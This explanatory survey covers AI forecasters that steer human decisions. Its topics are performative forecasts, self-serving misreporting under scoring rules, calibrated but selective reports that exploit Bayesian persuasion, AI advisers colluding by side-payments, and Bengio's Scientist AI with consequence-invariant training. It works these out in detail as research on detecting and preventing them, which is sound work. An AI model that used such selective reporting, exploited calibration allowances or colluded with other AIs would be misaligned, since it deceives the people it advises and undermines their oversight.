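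or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. If the chance of a fall in prices is 0.7 and α is 0.25, the AI does best to announce 0.8. This raises the chance to 0.725 and reduces its expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.205. It has made the event more predictable and also exaggerated how likely it is. If α is 0.5, the AI does best to announce that a fall is certain, which raises the chance to 0.85 and reduces the penalty to 0.15.

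Some forecasts make the outcome they predict less likely. If voters hear that their candidate is nearly certain to win, they may stay at home and make the result closer. In Chan's simulations of this case, the expert understates probabilities above a half and overstates those below it.

Chan's remedy is to pay the expert a flat fee and penalize it if an audit finds that it misreported. If the expected penalty rises with the distance between the report and the truth, the expert does best to be honest, since nothing else in its payment depends on its report. But an auditor who could measure that distance would already know a good deal about the right probability. Chan also says it is unclear how anyone would penalize an algorithm.

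The decision-maker can instead ask for a separate forecast for each response to the advice, such as the chance that prices will fall if a tenth of owners sell and the chance if half do. Hudson points out that this removes the forecast's effect on the event if that effect works entirely through the response. But only one response will happen, so the other forecasts go untested and the AI can lie in them.

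### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes rewarding each of two or more forecasters for being more accurate than the others. With two, each forecaster's penalty is its own squared error minus the other's. Steering the patient to treatment B would still make the result easier to predict, but equally so for both forecasters, so the difference between their errors would not change.

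Suppose the composite uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each treatment. If both forecasters are honest, it chooses A and each expects a penalty of 0. If one reports 0 for A, the composite still chooses A because the other reports 0.6, and the liar expects a penalty of 0.36. If both report 0 for A, the composite chooses B and their expected penalties are equal again. But either can then gain 0.36 by telling the truth, which gets A chosen and exposes the other's false forecast. A forecaster can get B chosen by reporting 0.7 for it, but then expects a penalty of 0.65², or about 0.42.

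Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game the decision-maker chooses her best act and receives honest forecasts for it, without taking any act at random. He also proves that if the scoring is symmetric, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. If she randomises among a few acceptable acts, she can also get honest forecasts for those without ever trying the terrible ones.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know that treatment A succeeds with probability 0.6, but the second mistakenly gives treatment B 0.58 instead of 0.05. If the composite averages their honest forecasts, it chooses A, which averages 0.6 against 0.315 for B. But the first forecaster can get B chosen by reporting 0 for A, which lowers A's average to 0.3. It then gains about 0.28 from its rival's mistake. Using the higher forecast for each treatment would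 stop this lie from working, but a forecaster who mistakenly gave B 0.7 would then get B chosen however low the other's forecast for B was.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible acts for a simulated decision-maker. With ordinary scoring, the networks learned to influence her choice. Their forecasts for the chosen act became very accurate, but their accuracy across all acts improved early on and then fell sharply, and her utility stopped rising. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and her utility both kept improving. The second forecaster could be a copy of the same network, or the same network with some of its units switched off at random, so a user wouldn't necessarily need a forecaster from another company.

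Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for making outcomes predictable, but a shared stake in the decision can still lead both forecasters to report false probabilities. If each gains 0.5 whenever a patient receives B, both can report 0 for A without lowering their scores. If one told the truth instead, it would gain only 0.36 in score and lose the 0.5. Copies of one AI seem especially likely to share such a stake.

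### Scoring advice against outcomes it cannot affect

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, looks at how the outcome used for scoring is recorded. An adviser's report should be able to influence the decision, but not the record that determines the adviser's pay. Suppose the AI has forecast a flood at the house. An assessor who has read the forecast may be more inclined to count an inch of water in the cellar as a flood. A reading from the upstream river gauge would be safer, because the AI's report can't change it.

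Some influence may remain, and Della Penna works out how much the scoring can tolerate. Let ε be the largest difference the leak can make to the probabilities of the recorded outcomes, L the difference between the highest and lowest payments, and D the most that the adviser can gain from the decision itself. A lie is sure not to pay if its cost under clean scoring is more than

$$D + 2L\varepsilon$$

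The leak counts twice because it can both worsen the score of an honest report and improve the score of a false one. In Della Penna's example, an evaluator's fixed bias does both, so the adviser gains by reporting what the evaluator is inclined to believe.

Under the Brier score, L is 1 and a lie of size d reduces the adviser's expected payment by d². If D and ε are both 0.01, the condition rules out only lies larger than √0.03, or about 0.17. Multiplying the payments by 100 makes the adviser's stake in the decision almost irrelevant, but it also multiplies the reward for influencing the record. Lies of up to about 0.14 might still benefit the adviser, and in the insurance example they could cost the household up to 14. Larger payments can't reduce this loss much further, so reducing it requires reducing the leak, for example by keeping the forecast from the assessor.

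A careful assessor isn't enough in the treatment example, because the AI's report determines which treatment the patient gets, and only that treatment produces a result. Della Penna acknowledges this limit and treats random choice, compensation and zero-sum scoring as possible ways round it. Another is to score the AI against something measured independently of the patient's treatment. If a clinical trial is comparing A and B and hasn't yet reported, the AI could forecast both success rates for the trial's patients and receive a score for each. Understating A's chance of success would then raise the AI's expected penalty from 0.2875 to 0.6475, as it did with random choice, while the current patient could always have the treatment that looked better. But someone has to pay for the trial, and its patients have to be similar enough to the current patient for the results to apply.

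## Steering the decision with calibrated but selective probabilities

The remedies for false reports work only if outcomes can show that the reports were false. But an AI that knows more than it reports can steer the joint decision with probabilities that exactly match how often the outcomes occur.

Suppose a company has 1,000 projects to decide on, of which 300 are good and 700 are bad. The human gains 1 from approving a good project, loses 1 from approving a bad one, and gets 0 from rejecting either. The composite therefore approves any project whose reported probability of being good is at least 0.5, if ties go to approval. The AI knows which projects are good, but it wants as many approvals as possible. It sorts them like this:

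| AI's report | Good projects | Bad projects | Composite's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 300 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | Reject |

Half of the projects with a report of 0.5 are good and none of those with a report of 0 are, so the AI is perfectly calibrated. The composite approves 600 projects and the human gains 300 − 300 = 0. She would have gained 300 if the AI had reported 1 for every good project and 0 for every bad one. Without the AI she would have rejected everything, because a random project has only a 0.3 chance of being good, and she would also have gained 0, so the AI's knowledge has not benefited her. The rule about ties hardly matters, because if ties went to rejection, the AI could leave one bad project out of the 0.5 group and report 300/599 for the rest.

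The Brier score does penalize the selective reports, by an average of 0.15, compared with 0 when the AI reports everything it knows. But a forecaster who gave every project a probability of 0.3 would get 0.21, so someone who didn't know how much the AI knew could mistake 0.15 for the score of an honest, moderately good forecaster.

An AI with less knowledge can do the same. In the earlier example of a hundred houses, an honest AI sells insurance only to the owners of the twenty on low ground, where the chance of a flood is 0.6, and not to the owners of the eighty on high ground, where it is 0.1. An AI that earns a commission can report 0.3 for those twenty and for thirty of the houses on high ground. About fifteen of these fifty will flood, so the report is calibrated, and 0.3 is just high enough to persuade all fifty owners to buy. In total, the low-ground owners gain 600 and the thirty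 others lose 600.

A checker who knew which houses were on high ground could catch this by checking those houses separately, since only about three of those thirty would flood. Computer scientists call calibration within every such group multicalibration. It prevents the AI from mixing groups that the checker can tell apart, but the AI can still mix houses that differ in ways the checker doesn't know about.

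### Bayesian persuasion

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) worked out the general theory of this kind of steering in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants the right verdict. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can choose any kind of investigation, but he must report the result honestly. He does best with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows only 30 percent are guilty.

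Nobody deceives the judge. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and the theory assumes that the person receiving it is rational and understands how it was produced. The judge is willing to convict a defendant the investigation incriminates because that defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. But the investigation doesn't help her, since she gets 70 percent of her verdicts right, the same as if she had ignored it and acquitted everyone.

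Her average belief after the investigation must equal her belief before it. Here her belief afterward is 0.5 for 60 percent of defendants and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.3. Any spread of beliefs with the right average is possible if the sender knows the truth. Suppose a share p of projects are good. To give the report r to a share τ of all projects, the AI should give it to a good project with probability τr/p and to a bad one with probability τ(1 − r)/(1 − p). With p = 0.3, τ = 0.6 and r = 0.5, these probabilities are 1 and 3/7, as in the example.

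A composite takes the AI's reports at face value, so it doesn't need to know how the AI produces them. The theory still applies if the AI must be calibrated. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the distributions of beliefs a sender can produce are exactly the distributions of reports a perfectly calibrated predictor can make.

To find the best spread, let v(r) be what the AI gains when it reports r. The most it can get is

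$$V(p) = \max \sum_i \tau_i \, v(r_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \tau_i r_i = p, \quad \sum_i \tau_i = 1$$

where τ_i is the share of cases that get the report r_i. On a graph of v, mixing two reports gives the AI a point on the straight line between them. V is therefore the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. For the projects, v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 0.5. Its height at 0.3 is 0.6, which means that no calibrated AI can get more than 600 approvals.

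The reports that serve the AI best depend on how its interests differ from the human's. If it lost even a little from each bad project, it would gain nothing by mixing them with good ones, and it could report everything it knew. If it wanted only approvals but 600 of the 1,000 projects were good, it would report 0.6 for every project. The composite would approve them all, and the human would gain 200 instead of 600.

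Larger losses from bad projects don't protect the human. If a bad project lost her 4, the composite would approve only at 0.8 or above. The AI would then mix 75 bad projects with the 300 good ones, and she would gain 300 − 4 × 75 = 0. Whenever she has two acts and would reject by default, an AI that optimizes only for approvals adds bad projects until approving the group is worth nothing to her.

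She could do better by committing to a higher threshold than her utilities justify. If she still loses 1 from each bad project but the composite approves only at 0.75 or above, the AI can mix in just 100 bad projects, and she gains 200. But this composite no longer maximises expected utility on the reports it receives. If the AI is honest but unsure, the composite will reject projects with a 0.7 chance of being good.

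### What a small calibration error adds

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so any check has to allow some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, ask how an AI would make the best use of that allowance. In their model, the AI sees which of several kinds of case it is dealing with and knows the chance of the event in each. It reports a probability, and a person who trusts the report chooses the best act for it. If κ(r) is how often the event really happens when the report is r, the AI has to keep the average error within a limit ε:

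$$\mathbb{E}\,|\kappa(r) - r| \le \varepsilon$$

For the projects, the AI does best to go on reporting 0.5 for the good ones and add more bad ones to the group. If the group is a share m of all projects, the average error is 0.5m − 0.3, so m can be as large as 0.6 + 2ε:

| Permitted average error | Projects approved | Bad projects approved | Human's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 620 | 320 | −20 |
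| 0.05 | 700 | 400 | −100 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 700 | −400 |

A perfectly calibrated AI can withhold useful information, but it can't leave the human worse off than if she had ignored it. Allowing any calibration error makes that harm possible. If the AI had to report each project's probability of being good to within 0.05, it couldn't get any bad project approved, because bad projects have no chance of being good given its information. Selective reporting lets it place a large group of projects at the approval threshold, where even a small error changes decisions.

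More generally, Feng and Tang find that when an AI's gain depends only on its report and not on the kind of case, there is a best predictor whose low reports are too low, whose high reports are too high, and whose reports in between are exactly calibrated. Any of these ranges may be empty, and the AI in the projects example only overstates. They suggest that this could explain why neural networks' predictions are often too extreme, if the loss a network minimises in training is treated as the AI's interest. But they acknowledge that their assumption about the AI's gain may not fit all the losses used in practice.

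The AI can find the best predictor without serious difficulty. Feng and Tang give algorithms that compute it exactly in polynomial time when the limit is on the average or largest error, and approximately for other measures.

A stricter limit can even hurt the human. In one of their examples there are three kinds of case, in which the event has a chance of about 0.1, 0.85 or 1. The AI wants to report 0.9 for the second kind because the human would then choose an act it prefers. If the limit allows no error, the AI has to mix those cases with the certain ones, so the human never learns which cases are certain and can't single them out for an act that would give her very high utility. If the limit allows an average error of 0.05, the AI can overstate 0.85 as 0.9 and report the certain cases honestly, which raises her expected utility from 0 to about 2.2. Above 0.05, though, the AI starts to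 report some of the 0.85 cases as certain too, and in the example her loss from acting on those false reports is unlimited. She would have to know a lot about the AI's aims to set the limit in the right place.

### Learning to steer from past cases

Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender and receiver both know how likely each state is. An AI that forecasts from thousands of details about each case can't know how likely every combination is, and neither can the person it advises. Tang and colleagues study an AI that has only a sample of past cases to learn from. They replace full calibration with decision calibration, which requires the reports to be right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same act:

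$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y - f(X) \mid \text{the report leads to act } a\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every act } a$$

Here f(X) is the report for a case with details X, and Y is the outcome. Suppose fifty houses with a flood chance of 0.1 get a report of 0.2, and fifty with a chance of 0.2 get a report of 0.1. These reports are miscalibrated, but they satisfy decision calibration because the household declines insurance at either report and the average report, 0.15, equals the average flood chance.

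Decision calibration guarantees that the person has no "swap regret", meaning that she couldn't have done better on average by following a rule such as "whenever the reports lead me to approve, reject instead". In the projects example, rejecting everything she approved would leave her with the same 0, and approving everything she rejected would lose her 400. The guarantee compares only different uses of the same reports, so she can have no swap regret and still be 300 short of what the AI could have given her.

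Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal decision-calibrated predictor for the AI's goal. It runs a repeated game between two players. In each round, one player picks the predictor that scores highest on the AI's goal after subtracting penalties for violating the calibration conditions. The other then raises the penalties on the most violated conditions. The final predictor chooses at random among those picked in each round. The number of past cases the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate predictors, and doesn't depend on how many different cases are possible. With one person to advise, the AI does nearly as well as a sender who knows all the probabilities and is limited to the same class of predictors.

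Requiring full calibration instead wouldn't protect the person, because Tang and colleagues also show how to turn any decision-calibrated predictor into a fully calibrated one that serves the AI equally well. The steering can serve a good purpose. In one of their examples, a government agency wants the country to grow a variety of food, and its forecasts of farming conditions guide farmers' choice of crops.

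### How much the human can still gain

The human gained nothing from the selective AI in the projects example, but an AI that pursues its own goal sometimes has to reveal information that is useful to her. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, put a limit on how much she can gain from such information. In their model, the state of the world is a string of n bits. The AI sees the whole string, and the human knows only how likely each string is. She guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point for each bit that she guesses to be 1, whether or not she is right.

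Let R₀ be the score she expects from guessing without the AI, and R the score she expects when the AI sends the messages that are best for itself. If several ways of sending messages are equally good for the AI, R assumes the one that is best for her. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

$$R \le \frac{n + R_0}{2}$$

The proof bounds the sum of the two scores. For each bit, she gets a point if her guess a matches the true value x, and the AI gets a point if a = 1, so together they get at most 1 + x points. Summing over all n bits gives R + S ≤ n + P, where R is her expected score, S is the AI's, and P is the expected number of ones in the string. Anything that guarantees the AI a high score therefore limits hers.

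The AI can draw a second string at random, with the same probabilities as the real one, and tell the human that the truth is one of the two without saying which. She considers both equally likely, so she is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. Yachbes and Tardos show that this method earns the AI at least P + (n − R₀)/2. The AI's best method must earn at least as much, and subtracting that amount from n + P gives the bound.

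The AI can thus remove at most half of the errors she would have made alone. She can always get at least half the bits right on average by guessing, so R is at most 3/2 times R₀.

If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, because the AI can treat each bit separately, as it treated each project. Rejecting all 1,000 projects makes 700 correct guesses, and so do the selective reports, with 300 good projects approved and 400 bad ones rejected. If the projects were related, the bound would allow up to 850 correct guesses, a gain of 150, which is half of the 300 she could gain from full information. The bound is tighter when the bits are nearly independent. If every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be with independent bits, she can gain at most ηn.

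When the bits are related, a message that persuades her about one bit may also reveal others. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six bits and six possible strings, in which she expects 3.1 correct guesses alone and 3.9 with the AI. From one of the AI's messages, which it sends a fifth of the time, she learns that the string is either 100101 or 100110. She guesses 1 for both of the last two bits, as the AI wants, and gets one of them wrong, but she now knows the first four. The ratio of 3.9 to 3.1 is about 1.26, so the largest possible ratio is between that and 1.5.

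The ratio depends on how the human's payoff is defined. If she counted only her profit from the projects, she would start at 0, and no multiple of 0 could describe her gain. "At most half of her errors" is a more useful way to state the result. The result also assumes that every bit matters equally to her, whereas one mistake about a flood may do more harm than many about projects. The AI in the model sees everything and always prefers a guess of 1, so the result doesn't cover an AI that is itself unsure or one whose aims partly agree with hers. The bound is only an upper limit on her gain, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement on R₀.

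### Competition between advisers

A second AI with a different bias might reveal what the first one hides. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a person who can consult several AIs, none of which shares her utilities. They assume that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities comes close to hers:

$$\left| \sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - U_H(a,y) \right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every act } a \text{ and state } y$$

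The weights w_i are nonnegative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. Apart from the constant, her utility function lies near the convex hull of the AIs' utility functions. The paper's example is a doctor who consults several AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every AI wants the patient to get better but also favours its sponsor's drug. If all the companies have an AI, these biases can cancel out in the average.

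Two AIs are enough to show how this works for the projects. Each shares the human's gains and losses, but the first also gains 2 from every approval and the second loses 2:

| | Human | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a good project | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| Approve a bad project | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the two AIs' payoffs is the human's payoff. If she could consult only the first AI, it would get 600 projects approved. If she could consult only the second, it would tell her nothing, and she would reject them all. She gains 0 in both cases. Now suppose she can compare their offers and choose one. If the first AI offers the reports that lead to 600 approvals, the second expects −1,200 if she accepts. It can win her over by offering to identify every good project, and then it loses only 300. If the second AI offers to say nothing, the first can win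 her over by offering to identify every good project, and it gains 900. The only stable result is that she learns which projects are good and gains 300.

Collina and colleagues prove this in general for a person who tests the AIs and then picks the one that is best for her. Suppose the AIs are in an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and she gets more than 2ε less than a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. Any of the AIs could start behaving like that adviser, and she would choose it. Since none would gain by doing so, each gets at least as much utility from the present outcome as from the one the aligned adviser would produce. The same is true of the weighted average of their utilities. That average is within ε of her own utility function, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off, which contradicts the assumption. She doesn't need to know the weights, as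 long as suitable ones exist.

The AIs have to take each other into account. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence attorney whose utilities add up to hers. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Each adviser behaves as if he were the only one. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence attorney gives the same report for half of the guilty defendants as for the innocent ones. Even when the judge combines what they tell her, her expected utility is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone. Full information would give her 2. Asking several AIs the same question may therefore achieve little if their developers never had to compete for the person asking.

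### How close the average comes to a person's values

Collina and colleagues tested the assumption about averages on 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and on film ratings from MovieLens. For the films, the "human" was people's average rating. For the scenarios, it was GPT-4.1-mini, told to judge like an ordinary person. They made 100 "AIs" for each test by rewording a language model's instructions. They then looked for the weights on these AIs that best reproduced the human's scores, and checked the weights on items not used for fitting.

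| | Reduction in mean squared error with the best weighted average | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | About 52% | 100 |
| MovieLens | About 71% | 100 |

Both reductions are relative to the best single AI. Dropping the requirement that the weights add up to 1 increased the reduction for films to about 75 percent and left the other unchanged. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single AI. The researchers found similar patterns when they gave the AIs distinct characters, such as a utilitarian or a fan of action films, and when they compared real people's survey answers with those of nine language models.

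The film and survey results are better evidence than the moral scenarios, where a language model played the "human" and most of the tests used rewordings of its own instructions. Mean squared error is also a less demanding measure than the theorem's ε, which is the largest error over all acts and states. A 71 percent fall in mean squared error reduces the typical error by a little under half, but a few errors could still be very large.

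The researchers also simulated the competition, using small tables of utilities and up to six AIs. The person always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees and often better. In most cases, adding a second AI helped considerably. The simulations compute the equilibrium directly and assume that the person draws the right conclusions from what each AI tells her. Real AIs might not reach an equilibrium, because equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games, as Collina and colleagues note.

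### Shared biases and collusion

Averaging removes only the biases that differ. Suppose both AIs in the projects example gain 2 from every approval. Each gets 1,200 from the 600 approvals and would get only 900 if the human learned which projects were good, so neither has a reason to tell her. Adding a hundred more AIs of the same kind would not change this. Collina and colleagues show that the average utilities of a large enough group of AIs will probably be close to the human's, but they assume that each AI's utilities are right on average and that its errors are independent of the others'. Even then, for a problem with two acts and two states, their formula requires 254 AIs to get within 0.1 of her utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95 percent confidence. AIs that learned from much the same data, or from one another, are likely to share some errors.

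Paying an AI a fee when the human chooses it could help where the AIs share biases. In the model, each AI's payoff depends only on what the human does, not on which AI she listens to. If the fee were large enough, an AI would gain by leaving one more bad project out of the mixture to win her from its rival, and the rival would then have the same reason to leave out another.

Collusion would remove that pressure, because the AIs could agree to share the fees and keep the 600 approvals. Collusion is less of a threat when biases cancel exactly and the AIs can't pay one another. If every AI whose utilities count in the average preferred some outcome to the one an aligned adviser would bring about, the human would prefer it too, so the AIs couldn't all agree on anything worse for her.

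Payments between the AIs can change this. Suppose that on every approval each AI gains or loses what the human does, but the first also gains 4 and the second also loses 1. The human's utilities are still an average of theirs, with weights of 1/5 and 4/5, and competition without payments would still give her 300. But the first AI now gains 3 from each bad project she approves, while the second loses only 2. The first can therefore pay the second 2.5 per bad project to keep quiet, which leaves both AIs better off. The composite then approves 600 projects on perfectly calibrated reports, and the human again gains nothing.

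## Training a predictor that has no stake in the decision

Competition, payments and audits all deal with an AI that stands to gain from the decision. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train an AI with no stake in it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design called Scientist AI. A world model would generate theories to explain data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions with probabilities. They hope Scientist AI could help human scientists, check the actions that other AIs propose, and assist research into building more capable AI safely.

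Companies usually train language models first to predict text people have written and then to produce answers people like. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that both stages can give a model goals nobody chose. A model that imitates people may inherit their drive for self-preservation, and one that learns to earn approval may do things nobody asked for.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present a revised design and argue that training it would rarely produce a dangerous system. They call a predictor honest, even if it is wrong, when its answers depend only on its data, its prior assumptions and the form of its model, and never on the effects of those answers.

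### From documents to probabilities

The first stage, contextualization, changes the form of the training data. Direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a claim, recorded with its source and date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that claims its product is safe. The data would record that the company made this claim but leave open whether the product is safe.

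An estate agent's brochure might similarly become "the agent wrote in 2019 that the street never floods", which is true even if the street floods every winter. To explain why the agent wrote this, the system has to consider whether the claim is true. The claim is then a latent variable, a statement whose truth the system can only infer. The agent may have written it because the street is dry or because they wanted to sell a house, and readings from a river gauge could favour either explanation. A thousand copies of the brochure would mostly be evidence about how estate agents behave rather than about whether the street floods.

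Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Somebody still has to write a program that sorts an enormous number of documents correctly, because if it mistook a rumour for a measurement, the rumour would count as a fact.

The second stage trains the Predictor, Q. Given a context x, it returns the probability Q(y | x) that a statement y is true. Training moves this towards

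$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where D_n is a fixed dataset of n records and P_0 is a prior over causal models of the world, for instance one that favours models with short descriptions. P_n is the Bayesian posterior, which is what a perfect reasoner with that prior would conclude from the data. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, is 0 when Q equals P_n and positive otherwise.

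For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes latent statements that might matter, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. Suppose the household asks about floods and the Explainer proposes "the neighbour's wall sends water towards the house". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.4. It puts the chance of a flood at 0.35 if the statement is true and 0.1 if it is false, so its answer is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2.

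The system can show the household these steps along with the answer, so that the household can correct a step, which it could not do with the forecast of 0.2 alone. A household that has watched the wall divert water can replace the 0.4 with 1, which raises the chance of a flood to 0.35 and makes the policy worth buying.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, argue that the Explainer, which proposes explanations, doesn't have to be neutral because the Predictor checks its claims. They compare the pair to an untrusted prover and a trustworthy verifier. But the Predictor can only check what it receives. If the Explainer never mentions the wall, the household may not realise that the forecast leaves out what they know about it.

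In the third stage, a program called the scaffold decides which answers to release. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate how much releasing an answer, compared with giving none, would raise the probability of a harmful event H chosen by the designers. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, reaches a threshold α.

This guardrail is a veto and works differently from an expected-utility calculation. Raising the probability of H from 0.001 to 0.002 increases the log-odds by 0.69, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases them by 0.81. The guardrail treats the two increases as similar, although the second adds a hundred times as much probability of harm. It also doesn't account for what the user would gain from the answer.

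### Training without feedback from consequences

In the earlier two-treatment example, the AI could gain by lying because its forecast influenced the result that determined its score. The Predictor's loss compares its answers with what follows from a fixed set of past records, so the Predictor can't improve its score by making forecasts that change what happens next.

In what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training, no part of the training process may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its released answers bring about, or what anyone expects or wants them to bring about. Developers may not choose between saved versions by checking which made fewer errors after release, since the forecasts may have helped produce the outcomes. They may add those outcomes to the data for a later training run as ordinary records. Commercial pressure could easily lead a company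 to break the rule. If it kept whichever version its customers liked best, it would be selecting for consequences, even if every individual training run complied with the rule.

The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. It treats an answer as an intervention from outside, much as it would someone opening a sluice gate. Training must not use an answer's predicted effects to adjust that answer.

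The mathematical definition of consequence-invariant training relies on relabelling the possible futures without changing the past or any prior probabilities, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. The training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart in exactly the same way. Bengio and colleagues prove that such relabelling does not affect the Bayesian posterior.

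One of their examples shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. A forecaster announces the chance that the next step will be to the right, and any chance it announces from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the true chance. The forecaster can therefore control the marker while making only correct forecasts. It keeps the marker near position 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right.

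The symmetry rules this out. If the forecaster announces 3/4 at position 3, it must announce 1/4 at position −3, which pushes the marker away from 5. But a forecaster that always pulls the marker towards 0 passes the test, because its behaviour stays the same when mirrored. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries a problem has, but they don't analyse that number. A flood and a dry year aren't mirror images, so it is harder to tell what the definition would rule out for the household.

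### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training involves chance, since it starts from a random network and processes the data in random order. Even with no reward for steering, it might happen to produce a Predictor that causes harm. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. Their theorem is:

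$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{bad} \, R_{shell}$$

Both factors are defined using bands of Predictors with similar training losses. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are still random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the fraction of dangerous Predictors within a band. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in every band before training, and training can make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the bound is one in a thousand.

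The proof takes only a few lines. Training leaves the Predictor in some band B, so

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B \Pr(B) \Pr(\text{dangerous} \mid B) \le \sum_B \Pr(B) \, C_{bad} R_{shell} = C_{bad} R_{shell}$$

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, calls the work a formal safety case, but the formal part doesn't show that the bound is small. If C_bad were a million in the example above, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice, but they give reasons to think both are small.

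The argument about R_shell is that serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

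In a neural network, the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery never harms vulnerable people might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason. If 1 percent of Predictors had learned this, the fraction would be 0.01. Bengio and colleagues would count such a Predictor as dangerous, but they expect such systematic misreadings to be rare because the misreadings would conflict with the rest of the data and raise the loss.

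Their appendix makes the argument geometrically, treating a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, only a few of which matter for the harm. If ten of 1,000 dimensions matter, an arrow pointing in a random direction has on average 1 percent of its squared length in those ten, and the chance that it has 10 percent or more there is below 10^−31. This assumes that every direction is equally likely. The appendix acknowledges that the estimate gets worse if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises, since a band contains many Predictors with such errors.

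Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they tended to share some feature that helps with prediction. To check for this, they suggest comparing Predictors with similar losses to see whether anything visible to the training process, such as the gradients, distinguishes the dangerous ones. Researchers could also search a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it, especially because random networks almost never have the low losses of a useful Predictor.

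Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result. If training brings the Predictor close enough to the Bayesian posterior, the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. But this assumes that the posterior would be safe there. Suppose each of 200 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the guardrail's threshold is 0.02. Every answer passes, but if the effects add up, together they raise the log-odds by 2, which multiplies the odds of H by about 7.4.

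All these risks are also measured by the posterior's probabilities, so a Predictor that ignores some hazard doesn't count as dangerous if the data contain no sign of it.

### Forecasts with more than one right answer

Suppose the residents of a street can pay into a fund for a flood barrier. If the AI announces at least an even chance that the fund will reach its target, many of them join and the chance becomes 0.9. If it announces less, few join and the chance becomes 0.1. Both 0.9 and 0.1 are accurate once announced. In Bengio and colleagues' notation, a self-consistent forecast q satisfies

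$$q = Q(y \mid x, do(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q))$$

where the "do" term means that the system releases q as its answer.

Bengio and his co-authors have proposed several ways to handle this ambiguity. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested forecasting what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no effect on the world. That removes the ambiguity, but announcing the forecast can make it wrong. If the fund would have had a 0.4 chance without the AI, announcing 0.4 would reduce the chance to 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among self-consistent forecasts without regard to their consequences, for instance by picking the one that commits least about the future. In the fund example, 0.9 and 0.1 commit equally, so that rule can't choose between them. In the later paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit and audited criteria, such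 as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of H. If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

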